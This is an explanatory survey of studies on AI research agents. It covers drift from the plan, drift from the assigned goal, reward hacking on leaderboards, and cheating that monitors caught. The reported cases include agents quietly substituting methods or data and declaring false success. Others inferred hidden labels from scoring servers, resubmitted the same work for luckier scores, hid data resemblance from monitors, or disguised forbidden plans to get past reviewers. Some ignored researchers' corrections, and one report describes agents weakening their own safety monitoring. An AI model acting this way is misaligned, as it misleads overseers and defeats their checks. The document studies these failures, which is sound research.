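A conventional architecture search runs a fixed algorithm, so it follows its instructions exactly, even when they are wrong. A language-model agent reads a plan in prose and writes its own code, which may not match the plan. *Implementation drift* occurs when the agent builds something simpler or more familiar than the plan specified.

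Trehan and Chopra (2026) described this problem in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, after trying to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers with as little human help as possible. Their pipeline used six agents to generate ideas, form hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the results, decide on revisions and outline papers. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and shared their work in a common folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

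### How a tree search disappeared

One of the failed projects was about planning in an uncertain world, such as a grid of slippery ice where a step north may end in a slide towards a pit. The idea was to train a model of such a world together with differentiable tree search, a planner that explores a branching tree of possible futures and can pass its errors back to the model. The model would then become most accurate about the events that matter for decisions. Two outside researchers liked the idea but warned that it would be hard to build, and one also worried about how much computing it would need. The planning agents ignored these concerns and recommended the project as feasible within six hours on one graphics card.

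The method then changed in four steps:

1. Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time, but the training loop gave it whole batches. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps.
2. The run kept hitting the cloud service's time limit. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault in the method and did not try to work around the limit.
3. It rewrote the training script as an actor-critic, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. This removed the tree search.
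4. It recorded that the new version kept the project's core idea of joint training while being "vastly more efficient". The method was still called Stochastic-DTS, after the differentiable tree search it no longer contained.

The evaluation agent called the name a misnomer and asked for the change to be documented, although it also described the substitution as pragmatic and technically sound. A human researcher short of computing time might have made the same choice. But the project was supposed to test the tree search, so even an excellent result from the substitute would have provided no evidence about it. The experiment was also too easy to be informative, because both the new method and the baseline avoided disaster almost every time.

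In another failed project, the coding agent later reported success. The plan was to modify Dreamer, an established system that learns a model of its environment from images, so that the model would reconstruct what a vision-language model perceived in each image instead of the pixels. The instructions mentioned modern practices, so the agent rewrote the original code in a different programming library. The new version replaced the real rewards with zeros, which left the network that judges actions with nothing to learn from. Another line of code stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was meant to train, which disabled the project's one new idea.

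The agent reported "Hypothesis successfully validated!" because the new method matched the baseline. But the baseline performed 95% below established results, so the new method had only matched a broken system. The evaluation agent again caught the problem and rated the implementation's fidelity as low. The evaluation agent was less reliable on the project that succeeded, where nobody flagged degenerate results until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra trace such misses to evaluations that relied on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs.

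The successful project also departed from its original plan, but it did so openly. It began with the idea that a model's answers become inconsistent when someone tries to trick it into ignoring its safety training, which would make such attempts easy to detect. When the first experiment failed, the revision agent changed the question to why the method doesn't work, and the published paper reports that failure. Someone who wanted a working detector wouldn't get one, but they would know that from reading the paper.

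Trehan and Chopra list five other failure modes, several of which contribute to drift:

- *Defaults from training data.* In a project based on the card game Hanabi, the coding agent kept returning to an abandoned software package after people had told it to use another.
- *Lost context.* During long sessions, agents forgot earlier decisions and invented new settings.
- *Overexcitement.* Agents announced success despite obvious failures, and described modest results as the first of their kind.
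- *Missing expertise.* The plan for the Dreamer project used a fixed set of recordings, although Dreamer has to learn by acting.
- *Weak scientific judgement.* The tree-search experiment used only one random seed, which is too few to confirm or reject a hypothesis.

Four projects can show how drift happens but not how often. Trehan and Chopra did not count the failures systematically or test which of their countermeasures helped. They also ended most of the failed experiments themselves instead of leaving the decision to the revision agent, so the record doesn't show what the pipeline would have reported if they had not intervened.

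### Four faults under controlled conditions

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran controlled experiments on two open-source systems that write research papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth position. The system must develop a method to predict the label. Luo and colleagues used this task to test for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results by their test scores.

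Researchers tested how the systems choose benchmarks by offering them 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under meaningless names, and asking for four. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels, but when the researchers added the best known score for each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. A person who asked for a fair test of a new method would often have had it tested on easy datasets.

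Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to detect training on test data. A method that has not seen the test labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so its accuracy should not go much above 80% or 70%. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, although the brief included a script for loading the full set. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. It didn't disclose the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out of its papers as well.

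This is implementation drift in the data instead of the method. Testing code on a small sample first is good practice, but if the agent also uses that sample for the final result, the person gets an answer about different data from what they supplied.

The third experiment used two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. Luo and colleagues added errors to the test labels that lowered one measure more than the other, then checked whether the systems reported only the one with the higher score. When the brief listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which its score was lower. When the brief listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in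 16 of 40 runs, and instead used others such as training loss or measures it had devised itself.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose metrics to look good. The order of two items in a brief should not affect what a system reports, and replacing a requested metric is a failure to follow instructions whatever the motive. But the remedy depends on the motive. Someone who suspects an agent of hiding bad results has to check everything it reports, whereas if the agent is only careless about the metric, a separate scoring program can set it.

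In the fourth experiment, Luo and colleagues examined how the systems choose which of their own results to develop or report. Both systems make this choice with a language model that can see the test scores. The researchers took sets of five candidate projects, ranked by their training and validation scores. They reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst had the best, and compared the system's choices before and after. Each figure below comes from 200 trials.

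| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores therefore strongly influenced the choice, especially in The AI Scientist v2. In an ordinary run the different scores would mostly agree, so the system would often choose the same candidate anyway. But neither pipeline kept test scores out of selection, so the chosen candidate's test score was no longer a fair held-out result.

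Both systems date from 2025 and ran mostly on their default models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Luo and colleagues also found that a model checking for these faults did little better than chance when given only the finished paper, and considerably better when also given the logs and code.

### Tests of newer agents

Another way to test whether agents follow a plan is to have them reproduce published papers, since each paper describes a method and the result it should produce. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model graded the 400 runs from their logs and output files, and three people independently scored nearly all of the runs as a check.

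The agents reproduced the result in 73 runs. Their most common mistake, in 63 other runs, was to write their own version of the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In another 46, they ran the wrong experiment. These two failures accounted for almost half of the runs on papers without released code. The agents that succeeded at rebuilding a method usually compared the rebuilt part with a published number before using computing time on it.

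A lack of computing time explains few of these failures, although the tree-search project did drift when it ran out of time. Unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their allowance on average. Most agents stopped early, and many believed they had finished. They claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73. Overconfidence varied a lot between agents. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, claimed 19 and had 27. The two stronger agents also made unchecked rewrites less often than the two weaker ones.

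Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Kanke (2026) tested two of these in October 2026 in *rTaste*, a study of whether agents can judge which experiments are worth running. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. Each proposal had to state a hypothesis and a numerical threshold that the result would or would not reach. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then implemented each proposal without seeing which model had written it or what result it had predicted.

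Three language models judged whether each implementation was faithful to the written proposal and scientifically valid. They rejected 18% of Claude Opus 5.5's implementations and 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. These results are much better than Trehan and Chopra's, but the tasks were much easier. Experiments were limited to 45 minutes and took a median of 12, and the proposals had to be complete enough for a separate agent to carry out. Some of the rejected implementations were faithful but invalid for other reasons, so the rate of drift may be lower than the rejection rates. However, all the judges were models, and two of the three were the same models that had done the work.

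An agent that implements a plan faithfully still makes choices the plan leaves open. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) had agents implement the same research ideas several times independently, and found that scores varied substantially between versions that a model had judged faithful. In that study, the variation did little harm to the choice between ideas. Picking an idea on the basis of one implementation of each reduced accuracy by 0.023 points in one setting and not at all in the other. Judging each idea by its best implementation reduced accuracy more, as would be expected if some of the best scores were due to luck.

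A recent frontier model will probably carry out a short, precise plan, though about one in six of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts failed. Results on long plans are worse, but they come from older or cheaper models. Nobody has run Kanke's test on experiments that last for days.

### Holding on to a goal

An agent can also start out following its instructions but gradually depart from the objective it was given, which is called *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift is hard to detect as it happens, because it builds up through actions that each look plausible. To measure it, researchers need a task in which it is clear which goal each action serves.

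In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent manages investments for a fictional firm in a simulated stock market. Its instructions give it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some of the available stocks serve that goal and others serve a competing one, such as profit. The agent receives news about more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy clients. These messages put pressure on it to pursue the competing goal, but none contains an instruction to change goals.

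Arike and colleagues first ran each agent without any pressure and measured the share of its available budget that it put into stocks serving its goal. They then measured the same share under pressure. The drift score is

drift = (share without pressure) − (share under pressure)

or zero if the share went up. An agent that invests 80% of its budget according to its goal when left alone, but 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The comparison matters because an agent that never followed the goal well would otherwise appear to have drifted.

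All four models tested drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should spend its whole budget on that goal and ignore the alternative.

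These stronger instructions were not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to change goals. In a second test, the agent pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to its main goal of reducing emissions. A second score measured drift through inaction, which meant failing to sell the profitable but polluting stocks it had bought earlier. The agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer, and more through inaction than through new purchases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few polluting stocks it should have sold.

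Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell, so the length of the history was not the main cause. When they instead filled the history with nonsense replies from the agent, the agents became more likely to fail afterwards. They consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

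### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

By early 2026, the basic test had become too easy. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 rounds of trading under pressure.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a simulation from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. Each new model received the complete history of the first 30 rounds, along with the original instructions, and traded for ten more. They used a score based on what the agent currently held, so that an agent could recover fully by selling the wrong stocks:

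drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A score of 0 means all the money is in the right stocks, and 1 means it is all in the wrong ones.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the older model's drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In the hardest version, which included a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten rounds. Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones.

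Clearer instructions helped less here than in the earlier study. Menon and colleagues compared prompts with and without an explicit instruction to use the entire budget, including the stocks the agent already held. Adding the instruction took GPT-5-mini from incomplete to consistent recovery. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Some apparent drift is therefore a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction, and a clearer brief can fix it, but most of the inherited drift had another cause.

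When the developer of the garden-plant app learns on Wednesday that the classifier must run on a cheaper phone, editing the brief during the run may not be enough if the agent's history is full of work towards the old goal. Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then replaced that goal in its original instructions with reducing emissions, without announcing the change in later messages. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The developer would do better to announce the change or start a new session with a clean history.

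Inherited drift matters in research pipelines because an agent often starts from another agent's record. The long-running architecture agent described earlier read its whole log at the start of each session, and a second agent in Amazon's pipeline read the history of experiments to choose a new direction. If an early agent replaces a tree search with something simpler, a later one may treat the substitute as the agreed method and build on it. Using a stronger model for the later stages would not necessarily fix this, since several of the models that inherited drift did not drift on their own.

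But a trading simulation differs from research in that it offers two opposed goals and a nearly always obvious right action, while a researcher often has good reasons to depart from a plan. The pressure was also stronger and more persistent than most pipelines would produce. Menon and colleagues put the older model's actions directly into the new model's history, as if it had taken them itself, which may influence it more than reading about them in a log file. The effect was weaker in their second simulation, where agents decided the order for treating emergency-room patients and were told to put insured patients first. Most models recovered fully in that simulation. The studies show that a model that keeps to its goal on its own can fail to do so after a handover, but they don't estimate how often this happens in a research pipeline.

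### Binding the agent to the plan

A pipeline can limit drift from the plan by taking some decisions away from the agent that runs the experiments. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that produced 166 papers in 417 hours from nine suggested topics, with no human intervention during execution. They expected that an agent given a long plan might add experiments nobody requested, change the criteria for success, or declare success on incomplete results. These problems are hard to detect afterwards if the same agent both does the work and reports on it.

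FARS therefore separates the two. One agent writes a proposal that includes a hypothesis and criteria for success. A planning agent turns the proposal into what Tang and colleagues call an experiment contract, a structured file that lists the baselines, main experiments and analyses in order, each with detailed steps. Ordinary software checks the file's format and then gives the experiment agent one item at a time. For each item:

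1. The experiment agent writes a plan for carrying it out.
2. A separate review agent compares this plan with the original proposal and sends it back until it is faithful.
3. The experiment agent does the work.
4. The agent assesses its own result, and software checks that the required outputs are complete.

After the main experiments, another evaluation determines whether the evidence justifies continuing to the analysis. The experiment agent can't skip ahead or quietly drop a baseline from the list. A negative result can still become a paper, which reduces the pressure to redefine success.

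The weak point is the third step. The review agent approves a plan before the work starts, but the software afterwards checks only whether the outputs are complete, not whether they came from the approved experiment. An agent that hit a time limit could replace the tree search and still fill in every required field. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) calls this kind of gap binding drift, in which a person authorises one plan and the software executes another. Attaching a digital fingerprint of the plan to the final report doesn't prevent this unless something also ties the code to that plan. The paper presents binding drift as a possibility and does not test whether self-improving research agents show it.

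Human reviewers did find mismatches in FARS's output. Volunteers with access to the code and logs wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and 47 of those reviews, covering 39 papers, reported integrity problems. Twenty-two reviews described invented methods or baselines, and 21 described fabricated results. Tang and colleagues don't compare FARS with a version that lacks its contract and internal reviews, so we can't tell from these figures how much drift those safeguards prevented.

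The contract also covers only what is in the proposal, which an agent wrote. More than half of the papers, 94 of 166, were on topics outside the nine that people had suggested. The system was allowed to explore, so this broke no rule. But even an agent that followed such a contract perfectly would be carrying out another agent's proposal, and a person's wishes would have entered only through the list of topics and the system's general rules.

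## What happens when agents pursue a score for days?

An agent that implements every plan faithfully still has to choose the next plan, and in most pipelines it chooses based on the score. Over several days and hundreds of experiments, these choices determine what the person gets. In 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team tracks its own automated research runs, all published accounts of such runs. The accounts describe how the agents raised the score as well as how high it went, so readers can compare the score with what people wanted from it.

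### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak language model label training examples for a stronger one. Some labels are wrong, and researchers measure how much of its ability the stronger model still shows. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes what nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on this problem in five days.

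The agents' score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could share findings and code with the others. A server outside the sandboxes held the correct labels, and agents could have it score their predictions any number of times.

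Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour.

The 0.97 is probably slightly too high. The agents could query the scoring server without limit, so they were searching on the same data that produced the final score, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Luck may account for the last few hundredths of the winning score, but it can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

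Testing the methods on other tasks is a better check. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

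The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, then trains on the corrected labels. The improvement was half a percentage point, which could easily be noise. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many of the labels.

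Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes it only as one of the best and lists it with a PGR of 0.78. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at production scale. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their measure of the model's preferences was too crude, since they tried only one. Even so, they conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with. The researchers wanted a general way to supervise strong models, but the score rewarded anything that worked on this pair of models and this dataset.

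### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found several ways to score well without learning anything about weak supervision:

- *Regularities in the data.* The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. On coding problems, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them, because some models were right more often than others.
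- *Another route to the answer.* Some agents tested the code themselves to see whether it worked.
- *Selection on luck.* Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and built the next one from it.
- *Leaks through the score.* Agents used the scoring server's replies to infer some of the hidden labels.

Wen and colleagues tried hard to prevent shortcuts. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that agents could not infer the answer from difficulty alone. They predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught,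 and they ran the main search on the chat task because it was the hardest to exploit.

Running a program to see whether it works would be sensible if the aim were to grade code. It counts as a hack here only because the researchers wanted to learn how a weak model can teach a strong one, and PGR doesn't measure how the student arrived at its correct answers.

A standard safeguard, a second test set that differed from the training data, also failed. These sets included competition mathematics and harder coding problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still did well because the same patterns held there. A held-out test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on it, and researchers can't ensure that for a shortcut they haven't thought of. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

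### Several benchmarks at once

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a score that was harder to exploit. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys a command hidden in a document it is processing. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a small open model.

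The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. An agent therefore can't score well overall by neglecting one benchmark in favor of the others.

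Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They had to commit to a description of each method before training, and a monitor checked the code for forbidden data. The evaluator also rejected any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following precise instructions. For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark in a part of the system the agents could not read.

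The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then applied one of the leading methods for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

The most independent evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios, talks to the model and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody used Petri's ratings to choose among these methods. The chosen methods improved the rating in almost every comparison. For prompt injection it fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but for deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the agents had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the 82% figure would expect a more honest model than the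 one Petri tested.

The agents also beat people at proposing methods, with some qualifications. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to work out each idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers chose. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

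Anthropic says in its short summary that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", but it is more cautious in the appendix to the full report. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check was designed to catch only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to noise. General knowledge held up for eight of the ten methods and arithmetic for seven. The agents had to pass the check but gained nothing by staying well clear of the limit, so some of the safety gains may have come with a loss in an ability that users care about.

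In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Over about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri result. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is more encouraging than the earlier null result on Sonnet 4, but the agent was optimising the Petri rating itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues point out that the result covers only the ten failures they measured, and that a company's alignment training has to deal with many others.

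### How often the agents cheated

Chen and colleagues could estimate how often their agents cheated, unlike those who collected anecdotes about evolutionary search. After the runs, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the record of every method, including the agents' written reasoning, and then examined every suspicious case in full. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

| Kind of cheating | Cases |
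|---|---|
| Resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Making training data that imitated a benchmark, and hiding the resemblance from the monitor | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 |

Some cases involved more than one kind, so the numbers add up to more than 39. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The study reports none of the 39 among its methods, so the main results don't depend on any cheating the monitor caught.

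A search tries so many methods that a rate of 2.4% per method amounts to about four cheating attempts for each of the ten failures. Someone who launches one such search should therefore expect several. The rate also includes only detected cheating. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and their openness about what they were doing made detection easier. One agent described its resubmissions as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or select lucky runs less openly.

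### Lottery-farming

Most of the cheating in that study was lottery-farming, which took over an entire run at Arcadia Impact. The organization's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents, called workers, competed on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result, which all the workers could read.

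The researchers found the leaderboard a poor guide to how a run was going, so they developed a *goal-alignment check-in*. They copy a worker's conversation mid-run and ask the copy what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently without rivals or a leaderboard. Another model rates how well the worker's stated goal and actual behaviour match what the researcher wanted, from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome).

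Arcadia Impact points out that a worker could lie in its answers. The question about competition may also influence the reply, because it hints at what the researcher is worried about. The ratings are therefore most useful for choosing which parts of a long record a person should read.

In the first project, the workers had to teach a model invented groups of items, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a group's missing members. The score rose steadily and the researcher reported a good run, but drops in the check-in ratings revealed three exceptions. One worker had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public practice measure as uninformative and was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise at its level, yet made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row. It explained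 that only its best score counted, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

That worker's reasoning was correct. As with the best of 150 equal networks, luck alone raises the top score among 20 identical submissions, on average by about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise. A real improvement of that size might take days of work. Averaging the scores of near-identical submissions would have removed the incentive to submit duplicates.

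In the third project, workers had to write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the drafts. The project's researchers hoped the workers would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The workers had discovered almost immediately that the judges were inconsistent, scoring the same text 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. They all ended up resubmitting the same post and waiting for a high score.

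### Corrections that did not work

The people running the blog-post project noticed the problem and intervened. They left comments on the submissions asking the workers to try something new, but the workers just made slightly larger changes to the wording. They changed how much each part of the score counted, and the workers worked out the new formula, ran practice debates to test it and concluded that it was noisy too. They also supplied a draft that a researcher had been writing independently, which the workers submitted and then dropped when it scored poorly. After each intervention, the workers went back to lottery-farming.

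Arcadia Impact concludes that the workers put their original instruction, to maximise the score, above later instructions to do good science. How the researchers gave these corrections may also have mattered, since they left them as comments while the leaderboard kept rewarding resubmission after every attempt. A worker that received one request to explore and then saw dozens of scores favouring repetition had much more evidence that people wanted repetition. The brief may have made this worse by fixing the conclusion in advance, which Arcadia Impact thinks could have suggested that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

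When the researchers repeated the project with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions, the workers again resorted to lottery-farming. One worker restarted with an empty history, stopped resubmitting and began to collect data from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to pursuing the score. The empty history had helped, as one would expect from the experiments on inherited goal drift, but only until the leaderboard gave the worker the same incentive again.

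An agent can also read too much into an instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### When there was nothing left to gain

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the first submissions already reached the maximum score, so the score could not measure any further improvement. The task was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training on other data. The evaluator applied a fixed round of extra training to each submission and checked whether the backdoor was still there.

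The workers could no longer improve their position on the leaderboard, so they built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random further training did not remove. In a second run with one fewer worker, the agents again recognised that the score had reached its limit and built stronger tests. Arcadia Impact suggests that without a score to raise, the workers were free to pursue the spirit of the task, and adds that its best runs are generally the ones where the agents don't prioritise the score.

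This doesn't mean people should launch pipelines without a score. The workers were still optimising measurements, which they had designed themselves from their understanding of the task. Whether a backdoor survives is a fairly clear question, and a harder test is an obvious way to check. It is much less clear how to better measure the persuasiveness of a blog post. Arcadia Impact also did not run the backdoor task with a harder official score, so nobody knows whether the workers would have done worse under one.

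At Amazon, an agent also did something useful that its score did not require. One of the two systems that Chandran and colleagues tested represents each book as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to books bought by the same customers. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed that about 83% of the catalogue had no embedding, because no purchase linked those books to any other. It designed a fallback that used each book's text instead, and coverage grew 5.8-fold in a single experiment.

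No person had asked for wider coverage, and the score did not reward it. Chandran and colleagues say there is a trade-off between wider coverage and accurate recommendations. The agent could notice the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. The researchers believe that without those statistics, it would have kept optimising the remaining 17% indefinitely.

### Metric fixation

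Amazon's other system showed the opposite behaviour. It assigns each book a sequence of codes, which works like a set of nested categories. Books that share the first code belong to the same broad group, and those that also share the second belong to the same smaller group within it. The agent's main score was *weighted coherence*:

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities between books in the same group at the first, second and third levels.

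The agent discovered that it could raise the score by making the codebook, the list of codes available at a level, as large as possible. Suppose there are 10,000 books and ten codes at each level. The third level has 1,000 groups, with an average of ten books in each. With 100 codes at each level, there are a million possible groups and most books are alone. The few groups that still contain several books are very coherent because only near-identical books share all three codes. But the categories are less useful to customers, who want to find more than one book when they open a category.

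Chandran and colleagues call this problem *metric fixation*. The agent optimises the score it has without checking whether the score is the right one, the targets are achievable or the trade-offs make sense. In response, they limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were. They also explained in the instruction file why each measure mattered, and had people check the results between runs. These changes reduced the problem but did not solve it, and they conclude that the system can't run without people.

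In the end, they had three criteria: coherence, how consistently each group stuck to one genre, and the median size of the groups. None of the 15 runs, which together included more than 150 experiments, met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues take this as evidence that the criteria conflict and that no amount of tuning would have reconciled them. That conclusion is stronger than a failed search can support, especially since about a third of the experiments were wasted on crashes, repeats and trivial changes. But the failure persuaded people to stop tuning and solve the problem with a separate step after the model had assigned its codes. The agent could not have added this step because it was only allowed to change the model.

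The other four failure modes that they identified mostly waste time and money:

- *Fragile infrastructure.* In one run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the evaluator ran out of time, and the agent kept going until a person intervened.
- *Memory decay.* The agent tried training for 100 epochs at least six times, although the instruction file said that this had failed and not to test it again.
- *Stagnation.* In one run, the agent spent five experiments in a row adjusting an old design, with almost no effect on the score.
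- *Blindness to cost.* The agent treated a 15-hour experiment on several graphics cards as no more serious than a half-hour one.

The gains were still large. Weighted coherence rose from 0.348 with hand-tuned settings to 0.735, although the last part of the rise came after people changed the input data. The purchase system was scored on how often a customer's next purchase was among the six closest books. That rate rose from 3.79% to 6.90% on the best evaluation date and averaged 6.18% over 11 dates. All these measurements come from stored data. Chandran and colleagues were still running trials with real customers, so they couldn't yet say whether the improved scores led to better recommendations.

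### When did the score carry the intent?

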